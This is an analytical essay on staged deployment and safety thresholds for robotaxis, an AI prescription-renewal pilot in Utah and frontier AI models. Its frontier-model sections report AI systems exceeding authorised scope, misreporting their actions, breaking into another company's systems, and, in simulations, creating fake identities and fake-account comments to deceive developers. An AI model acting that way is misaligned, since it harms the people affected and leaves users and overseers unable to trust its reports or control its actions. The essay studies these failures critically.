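California law requires a company to test with a safety driver, then without one, before it can apply to deploy its self-driving vehicles commercially. On 28 April 2026, the state's Department of Motor Vehicles (DMV) adopted revised rules that added a minimum distance for each testing phase. California DMV's *New Autonomous Vehicle Regulations Strengthen Oversight and Enforcement, Authorize Trucks and Transit* (2026) gives the minimum as 50,000 miles for light vehicles, which include ordinary robotaxis, and 500,000 for heavy ones. According to the law firm Covington (2026), a company therefore needs 100,000 test miles before a light vehicle can enter driverless commercial service, and a million for a heavy truck, including 200,000 in California.

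Driving 50,000 miles without an injury crash is weak evidence of safety. At the benchmark rate of 2.78 injury crashes per million miles, human drivers would have an 87 per cent chance of no injury crashes over that distance. A car with ten times that crash rate would still have a 25 per cent chance. The minimum can catch very bad systems and ensures that every system is tested in some real traffic, but it can't show that a robotaxi is as safe as a human driver.

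The DMV's decision therefore depends mostly on the safety case, which companies must now submit to get a permit. It must cover at least 14 areas, and the DMV evaluates its substance and can consult outside experts. Before it permits deployment, the department must be satisfied that the company's testing shows no "unreasonable risk" of accident, injury or death. Covington notes that the rules do not define this phrase. California has published the order of the stages and the required mileage, but officials still have to judge whether a company meets the most important condition.

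The DMV also changed the evidence it collects during testing. Companies used to report every time they switched off the self-driving system, including routine and precautionary takeovers. California DMV's *Final Statement of Reasons* explains that these reports gave no meaningful insight into safety. A takeover now counts only when the test driver is responding to a failure that prevents the system from driving reliably. The new figure should be a better guide to whether a car is ready to operate without a test driver, although companies still have to judge which takeovers qualify.

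A company with a permit for one stage needs a modified permit for any of seven kinds of change to its service, including a change in the level of automation or in the days of operation. According to Covington, a modification brings further requirements for mileage, documents and the safety case. These requirements prevent a company from using an old record to justify a very different service. They also give companies a reason to put off useful changes, since each one may take months.

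In its January draft of the rules, the California DMV (2026) barred companies from charging the public for rides during testing, and the state's utilities commission has its own requirements for robotaxi services. A company that can't yet earn money from a stage has less reason to carry more passengers than its tests require, but more reason to rush through the stage.

If something goes wrong, the DMV can limit the size of a company's fleet, or where, how fast and in what weather its cars may drive. It can therefore move a service partway back to an earlier stage instead of either doing nothing or revoking the permit.

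### Utah's AI prescription pilot

Utah has a staged plan for an AI system that renews prescriptions for patients in the state. Doctors check the system's decisions at first, and it is meant to act alone later. The company Doctronic uses the system under a 12-month agreement signed in October 2025. The system can renew only about 190 common drugs that a licensed provider has already prescribed, and it may not handle controlled substances or change a patient's treatment.

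Published accounts differ on when that happens. According to Fortune (2026), doctors review the first 250 renewals in each category of medication before the AI can handle that category alone, and the company randomly samples 10 per cent of later cases. Becker's Hospital Review's *AI begins renewing prescriptions in Utah* also gives 250 per class. But Stanford FSI's *Utah Steps into Autonomous AI Medicine with Prescription Renewal Pilot Program* describes a real-time review of the first 250 patients and a retrospective review of the next 1,000. Healthesystems' summary of the contract matches Stanford's account.

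With 250 reviews per class, doctors would see a fair number of renewals for each type of drug. With only 250 in total, they would see little more than one patient per drug on average and could easily miss a danger specific to one drug. Even 250 reviews without a dangerous error would not rule out an error rate of about 1.2 per cent.

A doctor who checks a renewal before it goes to the pharmacy protects the patient and produces evidence about the AI. Checking it a week later produces nearly the same evidence, but by then the patient may have taken the wrong drug.

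In the first five months, the AI recommended renewal in 72 per cent of cases, and the reviewing doctors agreed with 91 per cent of those recommendations, according to TechTarget's *Physicians mostly agreed with AI in Utah's AI prescribing pilot*. For the other 9 per cent, they wanted more information, such as a laboratory result. If the AI had been acting alone, it would have renewed prescriptions without that information in roughly six or seven of every 100 requests. It referred the remaining 28 per cent of cases to a doctor, and the doctors thought almost a third of those referrals were too cautious.

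None of these accounts specifies how often doctors must agree with the AI before it can act alone. The contract, published as the Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Draft Agreement Between the Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy, Doctronic, LLC* (2026), does require Doctronic to report how often doctors agree with the system and how it performs against benchmarks in each phase. It also allows either side to end the pilot at any time.

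An overall agreement rate would be a crude exit condition, because some mistakes are much more dangerous than others. The Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Policy Memorandum* (2026), written in May, proposed removing flecainide, a drug for irregular heartbeats, from the list. For three drugs that prevent blood clots, it proposed asking patients about bleeding before every renewal and sending any worrying answer to a doctor. These changes would restrict the pilot where an error could do most harm and leave the rest running. The state's medical licensing board had asked in April for the whole programme to be suspended.

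According to The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026), doctors were still reviewing every renewal the AI handled in mid-July 2026, and the company expected to move to full automation soon.

### Stages for frontier models

Developers of frontier models usually let their own staff use a new model first, then selected partners, then the public. Internal use is a deployment stage even though no customer has access, because staff give the model real work, often with access to the company's code and networks. Researchers may also run it with its safeguards switched off, so the most capable and least restricted version may be the one used inside the company.

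A model can harm people outside the company while it is still only used internally. In July 2026, OpenAI's unreleased agents broke into the systems of Hugging Face, which was not using them. Thieves could also steal a model's weights before its release, and a model that helps write its successor's code could introduce flaws that outlast it. Internal use therefore needs its own entry and stop conditions. OpenAI in effect applied a stop condition in August, when it paused internal work with Astra that did not meet its stricter security rules.

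Internal use can also supply evidence that tests can't. Staff see how the model behaves during ordinary work, which helps to show whether it behaves better when it recognises that it is being tested. This evidence is better for detecting unauthorised actions by the model than for predicting misuse, because employees seldom try to commit crimes with it.

In April 2026 Anthropic gave selected organisations, including large technology companies, access to Claude Mythos Preview, a model with unusually strong hacking skills, so that they could find and repair flaws in important software. It did not plan to offer that model to the public. Each flaw the partners repair is one that later attackers can't use. Restricted robotaxi releases have no real equivalent to this benefit, because driving around a small district does not make the next district safer.

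OpenAI divided access to GPT-6 Astra by ability as well as by user. It began the release on 3 September with a limited set of organisations and planned to include paying ChatGPT subscribers within days. The public version refuses advanced cyber requests, and Axios reported that OpenAI would limit the full cyber abilities to a small group of testers. Most users could therefore get the model's help with ordinary work while its most dangerous skills stayed at an earlier stage of release. This arrangement depends on the refusals and classifiers, because a user who gets round them can use abilities meant only for the testers.

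Releasing a model to a limited group for a few days can reveal an obvious fault or an overloaded service. That is too short to show how well the safeguards resist determined attackers, who may need weeks to find a method that works. A longer stage would only partly help, because developers choose partners they consider trustworthy. These partners can show what the model can do when experts use it, but a year without misuse by a hundred vetted companies would be little evidence of what happens when millions of people have access.

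Developers can fill part of that gap by paying outside experts to attack the safeguards during the restricted stage, and by widening access in several steps while watching for misuse. If the restricted stage is meant to give defenders a head start, developers can't prolong it indefinitely, because the head start ends when another developer releases a model with similar capabilities and weaker limits.

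## Forecasting the milestones and the pressure when they slip

A developer that releases a system in stages usually has to plan the next stage before the system is ready. It hires staff, orders vehicles and often gives customers or investors a date. That date depends on when the system will meet its safety threshold, which the developer can rarely predict well. If the system still hasn't met the threshold as the date approaches, the people who promised the date have a reason to lower the threshold or test less.

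### Reliability growth

A machine fails less often as engineers test it and fix the faults they find. In the early 1960s James Duane, an engineer at General Electric, found that the average time between failures tends to rise as a power of the total testing time. For a car, miles can be used instead of time.

Let *T* be the test miles driven so far and *M* the average number of miles between failures over all that testing. If the average was *M*₀ after the first *T*₀ miles, the curve is

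*M* = *M*₀ × (*T*/*T*₀)ᵅ

The exponent α measures how well the team turns testing into improvement. If α is zero, testing makes no difference, and if it is 0.5, the team has to drive four times as far to double the distance between failures.

Suppose a team has had 20 failures in its first 100,000 test miles, or one per 5,000 miles. Its threshold is one per 50,000, so the team needs a tenfold improvement. If α is 0.5, that takes 10², or 100, times as many test miles, for a total of 10 million. If α is 0.4, it takes 10²·⁵, or about 316, times as many, for a total of about 32 million. A hundred cars each driving 200 miles a day would finish in 16 months in the first case and more than four years in the second.

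The team can estimate α by plotting *M* against *T* with logarithmic scales on both axes. If the curve fits, the points lie close to a straight line with slope α.

The average includes early failures that the engineers have since fixed, so the latest software drives farther between failures than *M*. On this curve the distance is *M*/(1 − α), which is twice the average when α is 0.5. A team that applied its threshold to the latest software would expect to pass after 2.5 million miles instead of 10 million. Both are reasonable ways to define the threshold, but a team that switched between them halfway through could forecast a much earlier pass without improving the car.

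### Why rare failures make forecasts worse

Progress slows because common faults show up first. If a team has fixed all of those and has 1,000 rare faults left, each causing a failure once in 50 million miles, together they cause one failure every 50,000 miles. The team would have to drive about 35 million miles to encounter half of them at least once. Fixing all of that half, without creating new faults, would only double the distance between failures.

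Rare failures also leave the team with little data for estimating the exponent α. With 20 failures and an estimate of 0.5, the usual statistical model gives a 95 per cent range for α of roughly 0.26 to 0.70. Across that range, the forecast runs from under 3 million test miles to more than 700 million. The team probably cares most about failures that could injure someone, and if only one of the 20 was that serious, it has a single point on the graph and can't fit a line.

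Even a well-measured exponent may not last. A fix can introduce a new fault, and a major software rewrite or a move to busier roads can put the car on a different improvement curve. More driving won't fix faults that need new sensors or a redesign. The schedule may also depend on how quickly suppliers improve their own products.

A team could forecast a range of dates for passing a safety threshold, such as a one in ten chance by next summer and an even chance by the summer after, and revise the forecast with each software release. Companies more often announce a single date.

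### Aurora's driverless trucks

Aurora Innovation, which develops self-driving trucks, has left an unusually good record of its forecasts because it published a measure of its readiness along with them. It first aimed to launch in 2023, according to Supply Chain Dive. In August 2022 it said in its *Second Quarter 2022 Shareholder Letter* (2022) that it would have a product ready by the end of 2024. It blamed the later date on supply chain constraints, which had delayed the trucks with back-up brakes, steering and power that it needed to drive without a person on board. It also set an earlier milestone, called Aurora Driver Ready, for the end of 2023, when it expected to have finished validating the driving system and closed the system's safety case.

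Aurora tracked its progress with the Autonomy Readiness Measure. Its *First Quarter 2023 Shareholder Letter* (2023) defines this as a weighted measure of how complete the safety case is, across all its claims, for the first route between Dallas and Houston.

| Shareholder letter | Readiness measure | Launch date | Aurora's account of the schedule |
|---|---|---|---|
| August 2022 | Not yet published | End of 2024 | Suppliers had delayed the trucks |
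| May 2023 | 44% | End of 2024 | On track for Aurora Driver Ready in 2023 |
| February 2024 | 93% | End of 2024 | Aurora Driver Ready now merged with the launch |
| October 2024 | 97% | April 2025 | "Modestly later" than intended |
| February 2025 | 99% | April 2025 | On track |
| May 2025 | 100% | Launched on 27 April 2025 | Last software and vehicle claims closed in April |

Between the end of March 2023 and the middle of January 2024, the measure rose by 49 points, or about five a month. The last seven points took 15 months, although at the earlier rate Aurora would have reached 100 per cent around the end of February 2024.

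Part of the reason is that Aurora was waiting for its trucks. It had estimated that the driving system would be ready at about 95 per cent and that the other 5 per cent concerned the vehicle. But the driving system was only at 93 per cent in January 2024, so it was late as well. Aurora's *Fourth Quarter 2023 Shareholder Letter* (2024) presents the merger of the two milestones as an "alignment" that would let the company use its resources efficiently, and does not describe the delay as a missed milestone. The merger may well have made the work more efficient, since the engineers now had prototypes of the launch truck to work with, but it also left investors without a separate date for the software.

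Aurora's software was still unfinished that autumn, when the company moved the launch to April 2025. It listed what remained: parts of the driving on surface streets, some rarer features of construction zones, and a few claims about the truck's redundant systems. It said the new date was within the margin of error it had conveyed throughout 2024 (Aurora's *Third Quarter 2024 Shareholder Letter* (2024)). Three months later the measure had risen two points, which the company attributed to software claims (Aurora's *Fourth Quarter 2024 Shareholder Letter* (2025)).

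Aurora therefore closed the last software claims almost 16 months after it had planned to have the whole driving system ready, yet launched only about four months late. The wait for the trucks had left slack in the schedule, which absorbed most of the delay. The August 2022 forecast of the launch date was quite good, missing by about four months when made 29 months ahead. The software was harder to predict, and the work took nearly twice as long as forecast.

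The readiness measure counts completed work, so 97 per cent does not mean that the truck is 97 per cent as safe as it should be. One open claim about construction zones could matter more for safety than dozens of closed ones. Aurora's letters do not give the weights, and the company decides when a claim is closed.

Aurora also reported the share of its commercial loads that needed no help from a person on the truck or at the roadside, and expected it to reach about 90 per cent by the launch. In the last quarter of 2024 the share was 79 per cent. Aurora said that a software problem in the first two weeks had lowered it, and that it was 88 per cent without them. A forecaster should be wary of excluding those weeks, because updates that make performance worse are a normal part of development. Aurora's *First Quarter 2025 Shareholder Letter* (2025) gives the next quarter's share as 95 per cent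 for the software that Aurora launched and 88 per cent across all versions. Here the higher figure is the relevant one, because the older versions were not going to drive alone.

Still, Aurora had told shareholders that it would not remove the driver until it had closed the safety case, and it delayed the launch when it could not do so in time. It began with one truck, in daylight and clear weather, and planned to add night driving and rain in the second half of 2025.

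### Tesla's missed robotaxi targets

Tesla made much bolder forecasts and gave outsiders less to check them against. On an earnings call in July 2025, a month after the Austin launch, Elon Musk said that its robotaxis would probably serve half the US population by the end of the year if regulators approved. The service then had about a dozen cars, which had driven 7,000 miles. *Tesla sells off after Elon Musk scraps his 2025 sales growth target* (Hetzner, 2025) observed that Musk promised in the same answer to be "very cautious" and to expand at a "hyper-exponential rate". Tesla gave no date for removing its safety monitors.

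In October 2025 Musk forecast that Tesla's robotaxi service would have 500 or more cars in the Austin area by the end of the year, and he wanted 1,000 in the San Francisco Bay Area. According to International Business Times UK's *From 1,500 Cars to Just 30*, it had about 30 in the Austin area and about 130 in the Bay Area on 31 December, and the Bay Area cars all had a person at the wheel. In early June 2026 Tesla had 59 robotaxis in three Texas cities, while Waymo had more than 600 vehicles registered in the state, according to the Los Angeles Times.

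Musk has blamed regulators for the slow expansion. Regulation may explain some of the delay in California, but it can't explain why Tesla had 30 cars in Austin instead of 500, because Texas had few rules to satisfy. Tesla got test permits in Arizona and Nevada in 2025 but had not launched in either state by June 2026.

In April 2026 Musk instead blamed the cars' caution, saying they were "programmed for maximum safety". He said some were "scared to cross railroads", did not know what to do at broken traffic lights, or drove in endless loops when construction blocked the road. He called these problems of convenience, but they are also the kind of uncommon situation that makes the last improvements in reliability so slow. If his account is right, Tesla accepted slower growth for the sake of safety. It could probably have made the cars less hesitant at railway crossings and expanded sooner,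 but with more risk.

*Tesla's driverless ambitions get regulatory reality check* (Huang, 2026) reports that Musk sounded more cautious about robotaxis by August. Tesla later decided to hold back mass expansion until it had added more of version 15 of its software. That decision is closer to a safety condition than anything in the 2025 forecasts, which gave numbers of cars and people but no failure rate that the cars had to reach first.

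For its investigation of Tesla's preparations for Austin, Reuters interviewed nine former video labellers and one former self-driving engineer (Telegraph India). Four of the ten said that the mapping and special training before such public displays were meant to make the technology look more capable than it was. Others described recent failures at basic tasks, such as stopping for school buses and making way for emergency vehicles. Seven of the labellers said they would not trust the software to drive them.

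These people no longer work for Tesla, and labellers see the clips managers assign them, which may over-represent failures. Mapping a route before driving it is also good practice, and Waymo does it openly. The accounts matter for forecasting because Musk based his predictions on the claim that the software would soon work anywhere without such preparation. If the Austin launch took months of special work, its success was poor evidence that Tesla could open dozens of other cities by December.

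### Uber's 13-mile target

Uber's self-driving unit was under pressure from inside the company. Wakabayashi (2018) based the New York Times article *Uber's self-driving cars were struggling before Arizona crash* on about 100 pages of internal documents and interviews with two people who knew the Phoenix operation. In March 2018, the cars were struggling to meet Uber's Arizona target of 13 miles per human intervention. They had trouble with construction zones and with tall vehicles beside them. That month, one of Uber's cars struck and killed a woman in Tempe.

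Thirteen miles is about half an hour of city driving. Waymo reported an average of nearly 5,600 miles between takeovers in its California tests the year before, about 430 times as far. The two companies drove on different roads and may have counted takeovers differently, so the true gap could have been much smaller. But if the figures were comparable and Uber's exponent was 0.5, then to catch up, Uber would have needed about 186,000 times the test miles it already had. No company could drive that much, so closing the gap would have required better software.

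Uber did have more useful measures. Documents that leaked earlier show that it separately tracked the distance between critical interventions, which prevented possible harm, and between "bad experiences" such as harsh braking (International Business Times UK's *Leaked documents reveal how often self-driving Ubers need human intervention*). They also show that the cars needed help about once a mile, so a target of 13 miles was a real advance. But the target was for a test programme with people at the wheel, and it did not show when the cars could drive without them.

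Dara Khosrowshahi, who had become Uber's chief executive the previous year, had considered closing the unit. He was due to visit Arizona in April 2018, according to 12 News. The local team saw the visit as a critical chance to show progress and wanted to give him a ride without any human intervention, the Times reported (quoted in Boing Boing, 2018).

He could have learned almost nothing about safety from such a ride. If a car needs help every 13 miles on average and the failures come at random, it has a 46 per cent chance of completing a ten-mile ride without help. The team could have improved those odds by choosing an easy route and practising it. A car as good as Waymo's reported average would complete the same ride without help more than 99 times in 100, so a passenger could not easily tell from one successful ride which of the two cars he was in.

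In October 2017 Uber also cut the crew of each test car from two people to one, despite safety concerns among some staff, according to Fortune (2018). Aurora made the same change for some of its loads in October 2024, when its readiness measure stood at 97 per cent and it had validated most of its highway driving. Cutting the crew is therefore not reckless in itself, but Uber did it when its system still needed frequent help.

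### Which pressures changed a safety decision

Investors, competitors, pay tied to deployment and a developer's own public promises all give managers a motive to pass a gate too early. For most of these pressures, there is little evidence that managers have done so as a result.

If the former employees are right, public promises changed how Tesla used its staff. It is harder to show that they affected the date when Tesla removed its monitors. In October 2025 Musk promised to take them out of large parts of Austin by the end of the year. Tesla missed that date by three weeks and then started with only a few cars, which suggests that someone at Tesla was willing to wait. But by one estimate its robotaxis were then crashing several times as often as human drivers. Tesla had published no threshold, so outsiders can't tell whether the software had become good enough or the company had waited as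 long as it felt it could. Aurora's promises had less effect on its decision, because it had tied them to a safety case and could point to the claims that were still open when it needed more time.

Funding limits how long a company can delay a launch. In August 2022 Aurora expected its cash to last until mid-2024, several months before its planned launch, which might have forced it to launch early or shut down. It avoided that choice by raising about $840 million from share sales in 2023 and another $483 million in August 2024, two months before it announced the delay to April 2025. Aurora called the financial effect of the delay negligible because it planned to start with very few trucks. But it was using about $143 million in operating cash a quarter, so four more months of work cost roughly $190 million. Nothing in its filings suggests that financial pressure made it lower its safety threshold,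 but it could delay partly because it had already raised the money from investors.

Uber's chief executive could have shut the unit down, and that threat to its funding is a plausible reason for a team to hide problems or hurry. About six months before his planned visit, Uber decided to remove the second person from the cars, but the timing alone does not show that concern about the unit's future led to the decision. People familiar with the Phoenix operation gave more direct evidence of pressure. They said the team wanted to show him a ride without interventions while it was struggling to meet a modest target.

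Executive pay is the pressure with the least evidence behind it. In November 2025 Tesla's shareholders approved a package that could give Musk up to $1 trillion in stock. One of its goals, according to International Business Times UK, is a million robotaxis in commercial operation by 2035. That goal rewards fleet size regardless of crash rate. At the same meeting, before the vote, the company's chair, Robyn Denholm, repeated the claim that Tesla's software was ten times safer than a human driver, which rested on a faulty comparison.

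But a deadline ten years away gives Musk little reason to remove a monitor this month rather than next. A bad crash could also delay him far longer than waiting would. In 2023, a robotaxi run by Cruise, a company owned by General Motors, struck and injured a pedestrian in California. Cruise lost its permit and eventually closed. A bonus for reaching a certain number of cars by the end of a quarter would be more dangerous, because an executive could meet the target before anyone discovered the faults. No public evidence connects Musk's award to a particular safety decision.

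Tesla expanded more slowly than Musk had forecast, despite competition from Waymo, which was ten times its size in Texas. The effect of competition is easier to see among developers of frontier models, because a model can reach millions of users within days of release and a rival's launch can make existing models look out of date.

OpenAI has twice faced reports that it shortened its tests to release a model sooner. In July 2024 The Washington Post reported that the company had compressed its tests of GPT-4o for catastrophic risks into about a week to meet a May launch date. One person told the paper that OpenAI had planned the launch party before it knew whether the model was safe to release. The company said it had not cut corners but acknowledged that the launch had been stressful for its staff.

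In April 2025 the Financial Times reported that OpenAI was giving its staff and outside testers only days to examine its latest models, compared with months for GPT-4. People familiar with the tests attributed this to pressure to stay ahead of competitors. OpenAI said that automation had made its testing more efficient and that it balanced speed and thoroughness well.

That answer is reasonable for some tests. A computer can run thousands of standard tasks overnight, and spreading them over a month would not make anyone safer. The answer is less convincing for elicitation, because experts learn from each failed attempt and may need weeks to find a method that works. Cutting this work short makes a dangerous model more likely to score below its capability threshold.

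These reports are better evidence of an effect than anything known about pay or funding, because they describe a change in the safety process itself and OpenAI did not deny that it had shortened its tests. They do not show that more time would have changed either decision, and neither model is known to have crossed a threshold without the tests detecting it.

In 2026, OpenAI instead applied stricter safeguards to Astra as soon as it could not rule out the Critical level, then took 25 days to reach a finding. If testers run out of time under that arrangement, the safeguards stay in place, so rushing a test no longer favours release. A competitor's launch can still pressure a developer in its final judgement of whether the safeguards are good enough, and Anthropic has made some of its own commitments depend on what other developers do.

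## Choosing what to do after a missed threshold

When a system misses its safety threshold, the developer can postpone or cancel the release, narrow its scope, add human supervision, change the threshold, or waive it for one release. Postponing, narrowing and supervising mostly cost the developer money. Changing or waiving the threshold costs the developer little at first, because other people bear most of the extra risk.

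| Choice | What it costs | When it is defensible |
|---|---|---|
| Postpone or cancel | Income, time and whatever good the system would have done | The fault affects every use, or nobody yet understands it |
| Narrow the scope | A smaller service, and no evidence about the conditions left out | The danger is confined to certain places, abilities or users |
| Add human supervision | Wages or slower work, and a new dependence on people's attention | A person can notice the failure in time and stop it |
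| Change or waive the threshold | Extra risk, often for people who never agreed to it | The old threshold was wrong, or a small, temporary exception does some good that no safer choice could |

Developers often combine these choices. Anthropic released Claude Mythos Preview only to selected companies and postponed a public release until it had safeguards for the most dangerous abilities, according to Axios' *Anthropic holds Mythos model due to hacking risks* (2026). OpenAI first slowed its work on GPT-6 Astra but said it would eventually release the model, according to Axios' *OpenAI's Astra model delay spotlights AI scaling risks* (2026). It then limited access to the model's strongest cyber abilities.

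OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* favours the narrower remedies. If the company's internal Safety Advisory Group finds the safeguards for a dangerous ability inadequate, it can recommend more testing, stronger safeguards or different conditions of release. OpenAI wants these recommendations to be "as targeted and non-disruptive as possible" while still reducing the risk. This is sensible when the developer understands the fault, but otherwise a targeted remedy may miss the cause.

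### A worked example

Suppose a robotaxi company has set its threshold at one serious event per million miles. In 12 million miles of testing, its cars had 30 serious events, or one per 400,000 miles, including those that a safety driver prevented. The company wants to launch with 20 cars that would together drive a million miles a year.

If the company waives the threshold for those 20 cars, it should expect 2.5 serious events in the first year, compared with one if the cars had met the threshold. The chance of a year with none is 8 per cent. The company could make the waiver lapse after the first event, which would cut the expected number to about 0.9, but each mile driven under the waiver would still be two and a half times as dangerous as the threshold allows.

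A waiver for the 20 cars would cover only those cars, whereas changing the threshold to one serious event per 400,000 miles would also let any larger fleet pass. With 2,000 cars, the company should expect 250 serious events a year at the new threshold, compared with 100 at the old one.

Safety drivers would have to prevent at least 60 per cent of the events to bring the rate down to the threshold, and they may not stay alert enough to do so. Driving a million miles at an average of 25 miles per hour takes 40,000 hours, a year's work for about 20 full-time drivers. The company can afford to put drivers in 20 cars, but a robotaxi business makes little sense if every car always needs one.

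The postponement could last years. If the cars improve along Duane's curve with an exponent of 0.5, making their rate 2.5 times better would take 6.25 times as many test miles in total, or 63 million more. A test fleet of 200 cars driving 200 miles a day would need over four years to drive them. If human drivers on the same roads have a serious event more often than once every 400,000 miles, the cars are already safer than they are, and the delay could lead to more deaths. The company would then have good reason to question the threshold, though it should have done so before the test.

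Narrowing the scope gives a much better observed rate, but one based on less data. Suppose the company spread its test miles evenly over ten districts, and in one of them the cars had a single event in 1.2 million miles. If it launches only there, the cars meet the threshold on the point estimate, which is the observed rate. But with only one event, the true rate in that district could be as high as one per 253,000 miles at 95 per cent confidence.

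The company also picked the district because its figure looked good. A company that searches its own data for a safe area will probably find one that looks safe, even if none is. If all ten districts were equally dangerous, with a true rate of one event per 400,000 miles, there would still be an 89 per cent chance that at least one of them had no more than one event.

The company can reduce this problem by choosing the district for a reason that does not depend on the crash data, such as lower speeds, and then driving new miles there. Three million miles without an event would meet the threshold at 95 per cent confidence. But if the true rate is one event per 1.2 million miles, the cars have only an 8 per cent chance of driving that far without one. To confirm such a small margin by counting events, the company would typically need about 100 million miles of driving, which would take 20 cars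 100 years.

In practice, the self-driving car company would have to accept weaker proof and add evidence from simulation and minor crashes. It should not treat the restricted launch as an outright pass, so it should probably keep safety drivers in the cars at first.

### The cancellation of GPT-6.1 Astra

OpenAI planned to release GPT-6.1 Astra in ChatGPT and its coding tool, Codex, in October 2026. The company had designed the model to handle more complex tasks with less human help, as Rai (2026) reported in *OpenAI shelves next-gen GPT-6.1 Astra model release over safety concerns*. On 28 September, the day before OpenAI's developer conference, The Wall Street Journal reported that the company had dropped the release, and OpenAI confirmed this the same day.

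*'More Deceptive Than Predecessor'* (Kanchwala, 2026) reports that the model did worse than its predecessor in two internal evaluations. One covered whether it stayed within the scope the user had authorised, and the other covered how it reported its actions. In some tests it did not accurately disclose what it had done.

Exceeding instructions and misreporting work are worse together. If a model exceeds its instructions but reports doing so, the user can undo the damage and give clearer instructions next time. If it exceeds them and misreports its work, the user may not find out until something breaks.

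Saachi Jain, OpenAI's head of safety systems, explained the decision by describing a trade-off between staying within scope and avoiding "laziness", in which a model gives up when a task becomes difficult. According to CBS News' *OpenAI holds off on releasing new model over safety concerns*, GPT-6.1 Astra was less lazy than earlier models but "didn't quite meet the bar" on scope and on communicating with the user.

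Suppose someone asks a model to update a database that its account has no permission to change. A lazy model would stop at the first error message, while a persistent one might ask for permission but might also look for someone else's password. If training rewards only the finished update, it can make the model both less lazy and less obedient.

The other options would have suited this fault badly. OpenAI had limited GPT-6 Astra's cyber abilities to trusted testers because it was worried about malicious users, but a model that misreports its work exposes honest users just as much. Human supervision would have been hard to rely on, since a supervisor who cannot watch every step depends on the model's own account. OpenAI could have lowered the threshold and cited the improvement on laziness as compensation, but it did not, even though the cancellation came at an awkward time.

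Customers still had GPT-6 Astra. Jackson's *Scrapping Astra 6.1 looks like a good call* (2026) notes that OpenAI said it would build later versions of GPT-6 on the cancelled version's base model while it worked on the faults. OpenAI therefore cancelled one version but kept most of the underlying work. In November, its *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026) described this as "holding back" a model when the company needs more time, which is closer to postponing a release than cancelling it.

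On the day OpenAI confirmed the cancellation, the UK's AI Security Institute, a government body that tests frontier models, published results for GPT-6 Astra, which stayed on the market. In simulations, the model attacked software suppliers without authorisation more often than OpenAI's earlier models had. For example, it created fake identities to deceive developers and posted comments from fake accounts to dispute accurate security reviews. It often seemed aware that it was in a simulation, but it also attacked targets that it had stated were real. GPT-6 Astra had never gone after the tempting targets placed around its task in OpenAI's own tests before release, so a model can evidently pass one test of staying within its authority and do badly on another.

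Some people suspected a publicity stunt, since calling a model too dangerous to sell makes it sound impressive. Jackson thinks this unlikely, because investors had been reacting badly to news about unsafe models and some users responded to the delay by promising to switch to Anthropic. The decision therefore hurt OpenAI, though less than abandoning the base model as well would have.

OpenAI did not give the scores, the pass mark or the number of tests when it announced the decision. "Didn't quite meet the bar" suggests a narrow miss, but a model more deceptive than its predecessor has got worse. Without figures, nobody outside OpenAI can tell how serious the problem was. It is also unclear whether the bar was a fixed level or a comparison with the previous model. A rule that each model must be no worse than the last would be easy to pass if the last model was bad. According to ITPro's *OpenAI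 won't release next Astra model over safety worries*, OpenAI also did not say whether it would keep testing the model internally.

### When competitors are the reason

Developers sometimes write the conditions for lowering a standard into the standard itself. Under the April 2025 version of the *Preparedness Framework*, OpenAI may reduce the safeguards it requires for a type of ability if it can rigorously confirm that another company has released a model at the High or Critical level for that ability without comparable safeguards. OpenAI must also judge that the reduction does not meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm, publicly acknowledge the change, and keep its own safeguards more protective than the other company's, sharing information to support that claim.

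In May, OpenAI (2026) still described this framework as the foundation of its approach, but by August the company was rewriting the framework, so the clause may change.

The argument for the clause is that safeguards achieve little if a criminal can get the same help elsewhere. If a rival sold a model that would write attacks on hospital networks for anyone, OpenAI's refusals would inconvenience its legitimate customers without protecting the hospitals much.

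This reasoning works for misuse but not for a model that acts without authorisation, because a rival's carelessness does not make OpenAI's model any less dangerous. If two companies each have a model with a 1 per cent chance a year of breaking out and doing serious damage, the chance that at least one does so is nearly 2 per cent. The condition about overall risk should prevent OpenAI from using the clause in such a case, if the company applies it honestly.

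The conditions also leave a gap. When the Safety Advisory Group judges whether safeguards are good enough, the factors it considers include the existing risk from other companies' models. A rival's release could therefore influence the decision without OpenAI invoking the clause or having to acknowledge a change. A company can also lower a vague standard in practice without changing its text. *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework*, a critical commentary on the 2025 version, objects that the framework's sections on safeguards do not specify how sure OpenAI must be that the safeguards work.

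In February 2026, Anthropic dropped its promise to pause if it could not put adequate safeguards in place in time. Its main reason was that a pause by one company could make the world less safe. Developers with weaker safeguards would carry on and set the pace, while the company that paused would lose its ability to do safety research on the most advanced models. Anthropic now promised to pause only if it had a significant lead over its competitors.

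This argument has some merit. A pause does not prevent a disaster if a rival builds the same model a few months later with worse safeguards, and a leading company may have more influence over laws and industry practice. But every developer can use the same argument, and if they all do, nobody will pause. The promise to pause was also most useful in a close race, because a company with a large lead can stop without falling behind, even without a promise. A pause would still prevent accidents with Anthropic's own models, whatever its rivals did.

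Max Tegmark, a physicist who campaigns for AI regulation, said that AI companies all "succumb to the incentives". He thought Anthropic was perhaps the most striking case because it had talked so much about safety, according to Axios' *Safety guardrails loosen as AI rivalries grows* (2026).

Anthropic now decides case by case whether to delay work, and it has still done so without the promise. Business Today reported that the company put off pretraining a recent model to strengthen security. In November, an Anthropic spokesperson said the company might slow down or hold back models even if doing so hurt its own interests.

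### Normalisation of deviance

A standard can also weaken without anyone deciding to change it. The sociologist Diane Vaughan called this the normalisation of deviance in *The Challenger Launch Decision* (1996), her study of the space shuttle disaster of January 1986. The shuttle broke apart after launching on an unusually cold morning, when hot gas escaped through a rubber seal in one of its booster rockets. All seven people on board were killed.

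Engineers had found damaged seals after several earlier flights, although the design did not allow for any damage. Each time, they analysed the damage, concluded that there was still a margin of safety, and approved further flights. They came to expect damage that would have alarmed them at the start. Vaughan found that they had mostly followed NASA's procedures and had not knowingly gambled with the crew's lives, which is why this process is hard to notice for the people involved.

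The shuttle had flown 24 times without losing a crew. By the rule of three, that record was consistent with a fatal failure rate as high as about one flight in eight. Each safe return was evidence that the damage was acceptable, but much weaker evidence than it seemed.

The robotaxi company Cruise may have been in a similar position. In November 2023 The Intercept reported on Cruise's internal safety assessments and chat messages. According to these, Cruise knew that its cars might not take extra care around children, and it could not rule out from simulations that a driverless car would have hit a child. The cars also had trouble detecting large holes in the road, such as construction pits. Cruise had kept its driverless service running while it worked on these problems.

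Cruise replied that its driverless cars had always performed better than its human benchmark and that the safety of children was its highest priority. It estimated the risk of a collision with a child at one per 300 million miles, said it had since improved on that, and pointed out that none of its cars had hit a child on the road. It added that no vehicle can have zero risk.

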